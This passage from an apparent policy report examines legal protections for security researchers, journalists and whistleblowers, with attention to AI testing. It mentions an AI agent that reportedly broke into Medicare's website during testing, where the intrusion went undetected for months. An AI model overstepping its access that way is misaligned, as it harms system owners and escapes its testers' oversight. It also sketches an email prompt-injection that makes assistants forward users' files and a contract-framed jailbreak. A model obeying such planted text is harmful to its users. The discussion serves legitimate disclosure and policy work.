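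Britain's plan would also protect only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, the one body that can grant chartered status in the field. Officials reportedly put their number at about 300, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people in the sector. They would have to run each test themselves, although in most security firms senior staff supervise juniors and automated tools. Critics called the accreditation rule "pay to play" because it could exclude academics, hobbyists, bounty hunters and people at small firms, who together find a large share of reported flaws.

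Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, praised officials for listening but said tying protection to credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act." Two people could run the same scan on the same server and send the owner the same report, but only the accredited one would have a defense.

Some of those briefed thought the reform was mainly meant to deal with the government's own legal exposure. They described meetings at which officials acknowledged that the Act was constraining the police and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC says its activities comply with the law. It wouldn't say how many of its staff hold chartered status.

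### Would a broader defense protect criminals?

The government reportedly worries that a broad defense would give malicious hackers legal cover, especially if it extended to breaking into attackers' own servers to study them. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is weak evidence, because governments don't necessarily publish the cases they decided not to bring, and the American rule is only a charging policy.

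In July 2026 a London court sentenced Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair to five and a half years each for the 2024 attack on Transport for London, which runs the capital's public transport. The attack caused an estimated £29 million in damage and disrupted at least seven million people (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). Portugal's conditions would not have protected them, whatever they said about their motives, because one condition is to cause no disruption. Prosecutors had also charged them under section 3ZA of the Act, which deals with serious damage, and a defense limited to unauthorized access under section 1 wouldn't apply to that charge.

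A broad defense would be riskier when the police catch intruders early, before they have done any damage. A conduct test can resolve some of these cases by requiring a prompt report. In the rest, a court would have to decide whether to believe someone who had been inside a system for an hour and had told nobody. Such cases are a reason for strict reporting conditions, but they don't justify refusing protection to people who did report.

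Accreditation wouldn't reliably keep out impostors either. The only person previously convicted under section 3ZA worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which vets its staff far more closely than a professional body vets its members. Chartered researchers could lose their title, which probably deters some misconduct, and a court can check the title in minutes. But the plan gets these small benefits by leaving more than 99% of the workforce unprotected.

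### What has happened to the bill

Seven months after the King's Speech, the law is the same as before. On November 26, 2026, Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported that the government expected to bring forward the National Security Bill, which would reform the Act, "next year". (The National Security (State Threats) Bill, which ministers hurried through Parliament from June 2026, appears to be a separate measure.)

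Earlier in the year, on February 24, a House of Commons committee had debated two amendments to another bill, on the cybersecurity of essential services. One would have required ministers to review whether changing the Act could make those services' systems more secure, and the other to review the case for a tightly defined defense. The sponsors withdrew both after ministers gave assurances about the direction of policy, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. The campaign, which has pressed for reform since 2020, wants a clear defense that covers both vulnerability research and threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. The plan described in May would not provide one.

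The same reform would give the police a new power, the Cybercrime Risk Order. Poireault describes these orders as civil restrictions on people the authorities consider an ongoing threat, possibly imposed before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Anyone who broke one could go to prison. Police chiefs want the orders partly for suspects under 18, whom existing orders don't cover. Flowers was 17 when first arrested. The chiefs expect the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. A young researcher without accreditation could therefore face restrictions on suspicion alone, before a defense that works only at trial could help.

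### One flaw in many models

Neither country's rules fit AI testing well. An ordinary jailbreak from a paid account may not be unauthorized access, in which case the researcher doesn't need the protection of Portugal's Article 8-A. Cases are difficult when a trick gives the tester something that belongs to somebody else.

Suppose a researcher finds that a sentence hidden in an email makes AI assistants forward their users' files to a stranger. The attack works on assistants from five companies and on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If each company's system counts separately, the duty to report starts with the first success, and the researcher must write to that company before finding out whether the others have the same flaw. By the time the researcher reports to the fifth company, the other four know how to attack its product. Thousands of people may be running copies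 of the open-weight model, and telling all of them amounts to publishing the flaw.

Belgium's system handles this better, because every notice also goes to one national authority, the Centre. It could see that five reports describe the same problem and could agree a common publication date. It would still have no power over model developers in other countries. A researcher who sent the first notice within 24 hours might also have to send dozens more as further products turned out to be affected.

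Portugal's deletion rule is also hard to apply to AI. Researchers must delete their data within 10 days of the owner fixing the flaw, but a developer may train its model to ignore one wording and find a week later that another works. If the first patch counts as the fix, the researcher must delete the transcripts that would show whether the second wording exploits the same flaw. If it doesn't count, the 10 days may never start, and other people's files could stay on the researcher's laptop for years. A better rule for AI would have researchers delete personal data soon after reporting, whether or not a fix exists, and keep the prompts and the model's answers with the personal details removed.

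Two other conditions could disqualify honest AI researchers. One is that researchers must not have created the flaw they report, but some plant training data themselves to test whether a model can pick up a hidden weakness from it. The other is a ban on social engineering. Some researchers get past safeguards by telling the model a false story, which looks much like social engineering, though the ban is presumably about deceiving people.

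### When an AI agent runs the test

Security firms increasingly look for flaws using AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. The British plan would require an accredited person to conduct each test personally. The Record found that the plan did not address whether an agent's work would count.

All scanning relies on software, so "personally" can't mean by hand. On one reading, an agent is a tool, so a chartered researcher who starts it and watches it has done the test personally. On another, an agent that chooses its own targets and methods is more like a junior colleague, and the plan wouldn't let the researcher delegate the test to a junior colleague. The first reading seems reasonable when the researcher sets the targets and can stop the agent at any point, but much less so when one person leaves a hundred agents running overnight.

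The stop rule would be even harder to satisfy. An agent can go from spotting a flaw to exploiting it in seconds, so someone would have to build it to halt at the right moment and check that it does. But an agent can also record every command it runs, and for a conduct test that log is better evidence than a person's memory of what they did.

People can meet a reporting deadline only if they know what happened. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, mentions a series of cases in which advanced models hacked organizations during testing. In one, an OpenAI agent got into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the intrusion took months to detect and disclose. If "immediately" runs from the intrusion, the testers in such a case miss the deadline before they know there is anything to report, but counting from discovery gives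 the most time to those who watch their agents least. A sensible rule would start the clock when a reasonably attentive operator would have noticed, and would make keeping and reading the logs a condition of protection.

Muncaster reports that British officials used advanced AI to find more than 400 flaws in public sector systems, and October's budget set aside £70 million for an AI-powered center at the NCSC to look for more. The government can authorize tests on its own systems, so its testers need no special legal defense. An outside researcher who used the same tools on those systems without permission could be committing a crime, even if they reported every flaw the same day.

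## Journalism shield laws: a New Jersey ruling on who counts as a reporter

A shield law limits what a court can make a journalist reveal. It lets the journalist refuse to name a source and, in many states, refuse to hand over notes and other unpublished material. Unlike hacking laws, it doesn't govern how someone gets information, and it doesn't excuse anything the journalist did to get the story. Almost every US state has a shield law or recognizes a similar privilege, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help.

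Judges applying shield laws have to decide who is a journalist, which became much harder once anyone could publish online. People who publicize flaws in AI systems may also need to know whether they qualify, especially if someone inside an AI company helped them.

### What a shield does not cover

The leading federal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972). Paul Branzburg, a newspaper reporter in Kentucky, had watched two people make hashish and promised to keep their names out of his article. A grand jury, which decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone, asked him who they were. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment gave him no right to refuse.

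The majority doubted that subpoenas frightened off many sources. It cited a survey of reporters who regularly relied on confidential sources, in which only 8% could say with some certainty that the threat of a subpoena had hurt their work. The Register of Copyrights reasoned similarly in 2024, when she looked for an AI research project that copyright law had stopped and found none.

The majority also called it "frivolous" to argue that reporters may break the law to get news. A reporter and a source could both go to prison for stealing documents or tapping a phone, even if doing so might produce a good story. Similarly, a blogger who broke into an AI company's servers to read its unpublished safety tests couldn't use a shield law as a defense to a hacking charge.

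The U.S. Supreme Court left reporters some protection, but it depended on the government's good faith, not theirs. A reporter can ask a judge to block a subpoena if officials are using the grand jury to disrupt the reporter's dealings with sources. Justice Powell, who cast the deciding vote, added that judges should weigh press freedom against the need for evidence case by case. Most federal appeals courts have since recognized a qualified privilege, which a strong enough need for the evidence can overcome.

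The Court left states free to write stronger rules, and New Jersey's law is among the strongest. Its protection is absolute in defamation suits, so a judge who finds that someone qualifies can't order them to name a source, however badly the other side needs the name.

### A data breach and a message board

Shellee Hale, a life coach in Washington State, began investigating the online pornography business after men pretending to want coaching exposed themselves to her over webcams. In late 2007 she looked into a security breach at Too Much Media, a New Jersey company whose software calculated the commissions that pornography sites owed for referrals. The breach may have exposed the personal details of thousands of customers who thought they had signed up anonymously.

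Hale said she had gone to six trade shows, interviewed people in the industry and talked to sources in confidence. She planned an online news magazine called Pornafia but never launched it. She instead wrote about the breach on Oprano, an industry message board. Her posts suggested that Too Much Media had profited from the breach and that its owners had threatened people who asked questions.

The company sued her for defamation in 2008 and wanted to question her under oath. Hale replied that she was a reporter and that the shield law protected her sources. Two courts ruled against her. The Supreme Court of New Jersey also ruled against her, unanimously, in *Too Much Media, LLC v. Hale* (2011), but it rejected much of the lower court's reasoning.

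### The lower court's list of habits

The appeals court had considered whether Hale followed a list of reporters' usual practices. It didn't require all of them, but it found that she had shown none. The higher court found that most of the list wasn't in the text of the law.

| What the appeals court looked for | Why the higher court did not require it |
|---|---|
| An agreement to keep sources confidential | The law also covers sources who never asked for secrecy |
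| Telling sources that she was a reporter | Only someone who deliberately hides it loses protection |
| Credentials or a recognized employer | The law requires a connection to a news outlet, which need not be a traditional one |
| Fact-checking, editing and disclosing conflicts of interest | The law isn't limited to professionals who follow certain norms |
| Notes of her interviews | The same reason |

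The appeals court had also criticized Hale for never asking the company for its side and for mostly assembling what other people had written.

The higher court was right to drop the list. Newspapers had told the court that practice varies widely, so a genuine reporter could fail the test, even though many of the habits it listed are signs of careful work. A dishonest person could pass fairly easily by keeping notes and telling people they were a reporter. New York had limited its shield to "professional journalists", and the court took New Jersey's broader wording to be deliberate.

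### Why Hale still lost

Under the New Jersey law, a person has to show that they have a connection to news media, that their purpose was to gather or publish news, and that they got the material in the course of professional newsgathering. Hale failed to show the connection to news media. The law lists outlets such as newspapers, magazines, radio and television, and also covers "similar" ones. The court compared a message board to a pamphlet of letters to the editor that no editor had screened. Hale's magazine, Pornafia, might have qualified eventually, but she couldn't rely on it because she had never launched it.

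The court contrasted her posts with the websites in a California case, *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). Apple wanted to know who had leaked plans for an unreleased product to sites that covered its computers. The California judges protected the sites' operators, reasoning that openly publishing news on one's own news site was "conceptually indistinguishable from publishing a newspaper". They did not extend this protection to casual visitors who comment on an open forum.

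Protection therefore depends heavily on where a person publishes. Hale would have had a better claim if she had put the same words on a working site of her own, even with the same research and motives. The court accepted that "a single blogger might qualify", so she wouldn't have needed an employer or a staff.

Status still affects how much proof a person needs. The court expected a newspaper or television reporter to win protection with little more than a signed statement, while "self-appointed journalists" with little track record would probably face a fuller hearing. The trial judge would not accept Hale's signed statement that she was a reporter, because she had earlier sworn that she didn't know where the company's owners lived or were based, although her own posts placed the company in New Jersey. The argument over the shield delayed the defamation suit for two years, according to Claims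 Journal's *New Jersey Court Denies Blogger Shield Protection* (2011), and few unpaid researchers could afford such a long legal dispute, even if they won.

### A rude blogger who passed

Two years later, Tina Renna won under the same test, though her writing was far less polished than most reporters'. She ran a blog for a nonprofit group that looked for waste and corruption in Union County, New Jersey. After Hurricane Sandy, she wrote that she knew of about 16 county employees who had taken county generators for their own use. Prosecutors ordered her to name them to a grand jury.

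They had many reasons to say she was not a journalist. She swore in her posts, made spelling mistakes, had plagiarized once, didn't ask officials for comment, and had called county employees "Nazis". The county had dismissed her husband, who later ran for office there. Until two days before the hearing, neither she nor her fellow bloggers had called themselves journalists in their posts.

In the New Jersey Superior Court's *In re January 11, 2013 Subpoena by the Grand Jury* (2013), the judge ruled that the shield law protected Renna. She had posted about once a week since 2005 and spent 10 to 20 hours a week on the work. She went to county meetings, filed public-records requests and broke stories that other media had not covered. The judge saw no conflict between being an activist and being a reporter, and pointed out that many national magazines take political sides.

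Renna's long record of weekly posts is much better evidence than a press card. It is public and dated, and an impostor could match it only by spending years doing what a reporter does. It is weak evidence of her motives, which may have included revenge. But everyone starts without such a record, so a person whose first post exposes something important may fail a test that relies on one.

### Intent at the start

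Federal courts have no shield statute to interpret, and several of them consider intent instead. The test comes from *von Bulow by Auersperg v. von Bulow*, a 1987 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Andrea Reynolds was the companion of Claus von Bulow, whom a jury had acquitted of trying to murder his wife. The wife's children then sued on her behalf and demanded that Reynolds hand over the manuscript of her book about the case, her notes from the trial, and investigators' reports she had commissioned on the children's lifestyles.

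The court held that a person claiming the privilege must have intended to inform the public from the moment they began gathering the material. Reynolds had told the judge that she ordered the reports to establish the children's credibility, both for the criminal case and for her "own peace of mind". The court rejected her claim and upheld an order finding her in contempt.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit added in *In re Madden* (1998) that the person must be doing investigative reporting and gathering news. Mark Madden recorded commentaries for a professional wrestling company's telephone hotline and refused to name his sources when a rival company demanded them. A lower court had thought his intent to reach the public was enough. But he worked for the company whose events he was promoting, and he admitted that his announcements were as much entertainment as journalism.

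This test depends on whether a person intended to publish when they gathered the information. The timing requirement stops people from deciding that they were journalists only once a subpoena arrives. It suits AI testing badly, though, because people often find a jailbreak while using a chatbot for something else and decide to publish afterwards. On a strict reading, the privilege would cover their later tests but not the conversation in which they found the flaw. The test also doesn't exclude someone who planned from the start to publish a working attack for criminals to use. New Jersey's court declined to rely on intent alone because the state's law also requires a connection to news media.

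### The PRESS Act and the Justice Department's rules

The PRESS Act, a bill in Congress, would create the first federal shield law. It defines a journalist as someone who regularly gathers, writes or publishes news or other information of public interest for a public audience. This definition depends on a person's conduct over time and requires no employer or credential. WYDaily's *Journalism Educators, Trade Organizations Endorse Bipartisan Federal Shield Law* (2023) notes that the bill would cover citizen journalists. It would also stop the government from bypassing reporters by going to their phone or email companies. MediaPost's *PRESS Act to Protect Journalists And Sources Reintroduced In Congress* lists the bill's exceptions, including terrorism against the United States, imminent violence and offenses against minors.

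The House of Representatives passed the bill unanimously, but the Senate has never passed it. It came close in 2024. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* recounts that Donald Trump, who had just won re-election, then told Republicans to kill it. Senator Tom Cotton blocked it that December. In November 2026 the foundation was asking the newly elected Congress to try again.

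Without a statute, reporters facing federal prosecutors depend largely on the Justice Department's own rules. The first set, from 1970, required prosecutors to look for the information elsewhere before going to the press, and to get the Attorney General's approval for a subpoena. The majority in *Branzburg* thought those rules might settle most disputes. In 2022 the department largely barred its lawyers from seeking journalists' records. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew that protection in April 2025, so prosecutors investigating leaks could again use subpoenas and search warrants to find a reporter's sources. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says journalists who report what whistleblowers tell them have since faced repeated subpoenas and threats.

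The 2022 policy on hacking charges rests on the same footing, though it has outlasted the rules for reporters.

### The case against licensing, and a register of AI researchers

Legislators could avoid a lot of litigation by keeping an official list of journalists. Reporters could then prove their status by showing a card, without a two-year dispute over whether posting on message boards counts as journalism.

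Press-freedom advocates have long opposed this, because whoever keeps the list can leave critics off it. Even if the keeper is fair, a reporter who has to renew a license has a reason to soften coverage of the people who renew it. The *Branzburg* majority made a related argument against creating any privilege. Judges would have to decide which kinds of journalist qualified, although press freedom belongs to the "lonely pamphleteer" as much as to a large publisher. The majority added that academic researchers, novelists and pollsters inform the public too. In 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that a country may not bar people from journalism because they don't belong to a professional association.

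How strongly this counts against a register of AI researchers depends on the register's purpose. If researchers must be on it to test or publish lawfully, it is a license, and all the objections apply, especially if AI companies run it. Britain's plan to give only accredited researchers a defense to hacking charges comes close to such a license.

A voluntary register is easier to defend if people who aren't on it can still earn protection through their conduct. Registered researchers would get a quick answer, much as New Jersey lets a newspaper reporter rely on a signed statement. Everyone else would have to prove more. Even then, companies might stop dealing with unregistered researchers. The register would need clear grounds for refusal, an appeal to someone outside the industry, and a way for researchers to join without publishing their names.

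The objection is weaker when a company is deciding whom to trust with something dangerous. People have a right to publish criticism without permission, but not to use a model with its safeguards removed. A company can reasonably check identities before granting that access, as long as it doesn't treat everyone it hasn't checked as an attacker.

### People who looked like reporters

Reynolds is a good example of how little credentials prove. She produced a 1979 press card from Polish Radio and Television and a letter from a former *New York Post* editor who had asked her to cover the von Bulow trial. She also said that the *Post* had got her a press pass and that she had drafted an article for the German magazine *Stern*. But *Stern* had named her husband as the author, the *Post* had never printed her work, and she admitted she had never published anything under her own name.

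She may really have meant to publish her book. She would have passed a status test that looked only at cards and letters, but she failed the intent test and would fail the PRESS Act's requirement of regular work. Her case might have been harder to decide in New Jersey, because courts there have protected the author of a nonfiction book.

A clearer case of impersonation came in 2007, when an FBI agent looking for the source of bomb threats against a high school in Washington State posed as an Associated Press journalist. The agent sent the suspect, a 15-year-old, a link that secretly installed software to locate him. The agent had no intention of publishing news and would have failed every test that courts use, but only the teenager had to judge the claim, with just an email to go on. An AI company's employee who gets a message from an unknown "researcher" is in much the same position, and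 looking up what the person has published is a better check than reading their signature.

Another kind of impostor does real reporting for a hidden client. Too Much Media's lawyer told reporters he believed somebody else had put Hale up to her posts, and the company argued that her purpose was commercial because her personal lawyer also represented its main competitor. Nobody proved this, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey did not need to decide it. But an established blogger secretly paid by a rival would probably pass New Jersey's test. In an earlier case, the state's courts refused the shield to a public relations firm whose press releases had blamed another company for an explosion at its client's plant. That firm had no news outlet, and refusing it the shield would have been harder if it had run a weekly industry newsletter.

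The majority in *Branzburg* foresaw a version of this problem, in which criminals set up a newspaper so that its staff could refuse to testify. Judges would have trouble exposing such a newspaper because the First Amendment generally keeps them from judging a publication by its motives or truthfulness.

### A jailbreak on a personal site

Suppose a contractor at an AI company tells a researcher that the company's chatbot drops its safeguards when a request is written as a legal contract. The researcher confirms this, reports it to the company and publishes the finding on a personal website a month later. The company then subpoenas the researcher to identify the source.

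| Test | The researcher has posted weekly for two years | This is the researcher's first post |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's three-part test | Probably protected, as Renna was | Doubtful, with a fuller hearing likely |
| Intent at the start | Protected if dated notes show a plan to publish before the testing began | The same, though harder to prove |
| *O'Grady* | Probably protected, as the operator of a news site | Arguable, since one post hardly makes a news site |
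| PRESS Act, if Congress passes it | Probably protected | Probably not, because one post isn't regular work |

The technical subject shouldn't prevent protection, since New Jersey courts have protected an insurance trade publisher's annual ratings report written for specialists. A site that explains what a flaw is and who is at risk looks much more like news than one that only lists working prompts. A researcher who posted the same finding on a public forum would be close to Hale's position, no matter how careful the testing had been.

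Renna had given one of her 16 names to the FBI, and the New Jersey Superior Court ruled that she had given up the privilege for that name but not for the others. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who mentions the contractor in a private report to the company could lose protection in the same way, so the report should describe the flaw without identifying who pointed to it.

The researcher also can't choose which court hears the dispute. Federal courts apply their own rules on privilege to claims under federal law, so if the company sued the contractor under the federal hacking statute, New Jersey's shield law might not help.

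If the researcher found the jailbreak alone, a shield law would add little, because there would be no source to protect and the company would already have a record of every prompt the researcher sent. The shield might still cover drafts, private notes and tests run on other systems. It wouldn't stop the company from closing the researcher's account or suing over the test itself. It also doesn't directly protect the contractor. The company may identify the contractor from its own records, and the contractor would then have to rely on whistleblower law.

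## Whistleblower laws: why Britain stopped making good faith a condition of protection

A contractor who tips off a researcher about a flaw in a chatbot may lose the contract once the company finds out. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to dismiss or punish people for reporting wrongdoing, and let people who suffer for it claim compensation.

Legislators who write whistleblower laws have to decide whether to protect only people who meant well. Britain at first required good faith, so its courts had to decide how much hostility toward an employer a whistleblower could have and still be protected. In 2013 Parliament stopped making good faith a condition of protection. Its reasons are relevant to AI testing, where companies also tend to ask why someone looked for a flaw.

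### The 1998 Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 took effect in July 1999. It covers workers who disclose information that, in their reasonable belief, tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health or safety, damage to the environment, or a cover-up of any of these. The worker must actually hold the belief, and it must be objectively reasonable, but it can turn out to be wrong.

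The Act set stricter conditions for protection the further the information traveled. Workers who told their employer faced the fewest conditions, those who told an official regulator faced somewhat more, and those who told anyone else, such as a newspaper, faced the most. A worker in the last group had to reasonably believe that the allegation was substantially true and couldn't be acting for personal gain. The worker also needed a reason for not relying on the employer, such as a fear of retaliation, a risk that evidence would disappear, or an earlier report, and going outside had to be reasonable in the circumstances. A tribunal can decide most of this from letters, dates and accounts.

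At every one of these levels the worker also had to make the disclosure "in good faith", a phrase the Act didn't define.

### Mrs Street and her manager

Mrs Street had been an administrator at the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre, a nonprofit advice service, since 1989. She wrote to the treasurer of Chesterfield Borough Council, which helped fund the centre, and accused the centre's manager, Colin Hampton, of fraud. She alleged that he kept a secret account, travelled abroad for other organizations on the centre's time, and had her work for them during hours the centre paid her for. She also showed her first letter to a councillor whom the centre had barred from its premises.

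The centre asked a councillor from outside its management committee to investigate, but Street refused to cooperate. The investigator cleared Hampton and, according to *Blowing the whistle*, by the trade union law firm Thompsons, called Street "at best misguided and at worst malicious". The centre dismissed her in January 2001 for gross misconduct and breach of trust.

An employment tribunal in Sheffield found that Street had met every condition of the Act except good faith. It accepted that she believed her allegations and had grounds to, but decided that "personal antagonism" towards Hampton had motivated her. She had known about the supposed secret account for months before acting, and many of her complaints were years old. One disclosure included a passing remark she knew to be untrue, and she had refused to help the investigation.

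In *Street v. Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2003), Street's lawyer argued before the Employment Appeal Tribunal that good faith meant only an honest intention, and that her conduct after the disclosure had no bearing on it. The centre's lawyer replied that it was common sense to exclude people who act on a grudge. The tribunal sided with the centre but, according to Thompsons, let Street pursue an ordinary unfair dismissal claim.

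In July 2004 the Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Justice Auld wrote that good faith meant more than honesty, and that tribunals should find it lacking when the "dominant or predominant purpose" was an ulterior one. The court knew that this could deny protection to honest people. Auld accepted that an employer who ignores a problem may well cause resentment, and Lord Justice Wall remarked that a whistleblower is "hardly likely to have warm feelings" towards the person they report. Resentment alone didn't disqualify anyone who still mainly wanted the wrongdoing corrected.

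That distinction is hard to apply to a real person. Nobody in the case could observe Street's predominant purpose, so the tribunal inferred it from her delay, her silence and the people she associated with. A frightened worker with no grudge might also wait for months and then refuse to talk to an investigator chosen by the employer. Hesitation is poor evidence of malice, because research quoted in Public Concern at Work's *The Whistleblowing Commission* (2013) found that 52% of employees who know of misconduct at work say nothing.

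Street lost because of how she felt about Hampton. She may have been wrong about him, but on the same reasoning she would have lost even if the investigator had found the secret account.

### How employers used the test

After *Street*, an employer could defend a whistleblowing claim by arguing that the worker had acted out of dislike, whether or not the allegation was true. Its lawyers could search the worker's letters and past quarrels for evidence of this, and they would usually find some when the worker had reported a manager.

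A nurse named Meares faced this defense in Kent. Soon after she returned from long sick leave in March 2007, her manager wrote to her, accusing her of lateness. Meares replied with a furious letter saying, among other things, that she would not be "bullied and harassed" and that staff had driven other nurses out. The employer never gave her details of the lateness, though she asked repeatedly, and she resigned in 2008. A tribunal found that the employer had treated her so badly that her resignation counted as unfair dismissal. But it rejected her whistleblowing claim because it found that antagonism towards her manager had motivated the letter. It reasoned that if she had really believed she was being bullied, she would have complained to somebody more senior.

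She appealed and lost again. In *Meares v Medway Primary Care Trust* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a tribunal didn't have to identify a worker's various motives and weigh them against each other, as long as it decided whether she had acted in good faith. The employer also didn't have to warn her before the hearing that it would accuse her of bad faith, as long as she had a fair chance to answer when the subject came up. A worker could therefore prepare evidence about the wrongdoing and learn only at the hearing that she had to defend her character.

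Meares's claim was weak for other reasons. The bullying allegation took up a few lines of a long tirade, and when the employer's lawyer asked what she had meant by it, she couldn't explain. The tribunal also doubted that her belief was reasonable, and it might have been able to decide the case on that basis without any finding about her feelings.

Personnel Today's *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers Centre* (2005) raised the concern that the Court of Appeal's ruling would discourage disclosures. This concern makes sense because people who are thinking of reporting a problem can check their documents but can't easily predict how a tribunal will judge their motives three years later.

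### The Shipman Inquiry's objection

The most influential criticism came five months after the ruling, from the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who had killed at least 215 of his patients over 24 years. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry, thought that patients would be much safer if health workers were more willing to raise concerns about each other. If a nurse reports a dangerous doctor, it hardly matters to patients' safety whether the nurse also dislikes him.

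In her fifth report, published in December 2004, Smith suggested removing the words "in good faith" from the Act. Parallel Parliament's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill Debate* (2012) records the passages that Lord Wills read to the House of Lords. Smith argued that the Act's increasingly strict conditions already gave "sufficient discouragement" to people who wanted to spread baseless allegations maliciously. She also wanted the rule to be closer to the test for malice in defamation law, so that a lawyer could give a worried employee one clear answer about the risks of speaking up. She thought a public-interest test might sensibly replace the good-faith requirement.

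Her formal recommendation, in The Shipman Inquiry's *Recommendations* (2005), was much milder. It asked only that the government consider amending the Act to give "greater protection" to people whose disclosures are in the public interest. The government took more than eight years to act, and then started from a different problem.

### The compromise of 2013

The problem was that workers could use the Act in private disputes. In *Parkins v Sodexho* (2002), a tribunal had read "breach of a legal duty" to include breaches of the worker's own employment contract, so a worker could present a complaint about holiday pay as whistleblowing. In 2012 ministers proposed protecting workers only if they reasonably believed their disclosure was in the public interest.

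Opposition peers accepted the aim but objected that workers would now have to meet two similar tests. In the debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Touhig listed four things a whistleblower would have to prove: the right kind of wrongdoing, a reasonable belief in the public interest, the right recipient and good faith. Courts took good faith to mean that the worker's main motive was the public interest, so the second and fourth requirements would largely overlap but apply different standards. Lord Wills proposed a compromise under which motive would no longer affect whether a worker won, only how much compensation they received.

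The government took it. Viscount Younger, the minister, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill Debate* (2013) that ministers didn't want to drop the test completely. Judges had told them the test was well understood, and he said a tribunal should be able to consider motive in some cases, even when the disclosure served the public.

The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* lets a tribunal reduce a whistleblower's award by "no more than 25%" if it finds that the disclosure was not made in good faith and thinks the reduction is just. The change applies to disclosures made since June 25, 2013. Before the reform, a worker found to have acted mainly out of a grudge would have received nothing under the whistleblowing law. Now such a worker would keep at least £30,000 of a £40,000 award.

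The new public-interest condition excludes some of the cases that had worried ministers. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* give underpaid holiday as an example of a complaint too personal to qualify. The condition depends on what the information is about, which a tribunal can judge far better than it can judge a worker's feelings.

### Did the motive test go away?

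In *Beatt v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can't escape liability for dismissing a whistleblower by showing that it thought the disclosures were unprotected or made in bad faith. Otherwise, an employer could avoid liability just by having a low enough opinion of the person it dismissed.

But tribunals can bring motive back through the public-interest condition. An accountant named Bibescu objected when her employer, which had doubts about her work, brought in a subcontractor to review it. She told the employer that the man seemed to be disqualified from running a company and didn't belong to a recognized accounting body. A tribunal ruled that this disclosure was not in the public interest because she wanted to discredit him. *Whistleblowing Claims and the Gaming of the System* (Martins, 2026) describes how the Employment Appeal Tribunal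 corrected the mistake. The first tribunal should have asked what she reasonably believed about the public interest, and a person can believe that a disclosure serves the public while also hoping it will hurt a rival. The appeal tribunal sent part of her case to a new tribunal. She still lost her claim over the dismissal, because the main reason for it was her performance, which her employer had documented before she said anything.

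Martins, who advises employers, sees a pattern of staff suddenly reporting regulatory problems when they face disciplinary action. Some critics of the 2013 change expected this. Brightmine's *Government amendment to whistleblowing legislation* reports the objection that workers acting in bad faith could press employers into a higher settlement, since bad faith could reduce their compensation by a quarter at most.

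The incentive to present a dismissal as whistleblowing is real, but much of it came from elsewhere in employment law. An ordinary unfair dismissal claim has required two years in the job, and compensation has been capped, now at £118,223. Whistleblowing claims have neither limit, so a worker sacked after a year had good reason to look for a disclosure to base a claim on. From January 1, 2027, the requirement falls to six months and the cap is removed. The law firm Kingsley Napley wonders whether this will solve the problem by accident. It may well do more than a motive test did, because it removes much of the incentive.

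### Reasonable belief in the EU, California and Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 goes further than British law. Its preamble states that motives "should be irrelevant" to whether someone is protected. People must have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true and concerns an area of EU law that the Directive covers. To deter abuse, member states must have penalties for people who knowingly report something false. If a worker reports a breach and is then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other, justified reason.

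The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extended the Directive to cover reports of breaches of the Act from August 2, 2026. Before then, the Directive protected an employee who reported such a breach only if the report also concerned an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. Its whistleblower section protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that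 a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

This test doesn't depend on motive, but its high threshold may exclude an employee who sees that a safeguard doesn't work but can't connect the failure to a disaster on that scale. Some of those employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of ordinary lawbreaking. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

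Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill, which has not become law, would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of dangers less extreme than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 requires.

| Law | Who has protection | What they must reasonably believe | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
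| Britain since 2013 | Workers | The information tends to show one of six kinds of wrongdoing, and disclosing it is in the public interest | The employer or a regulator, and others under stricter conditions |
| EU Directive | People who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, volunteers and job applicants | The information is true and concerns a covered field of EU law | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public under stricter conditions |
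| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law's own rules | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the same kind of responsibility who can investigate or fix the problem |
| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act |

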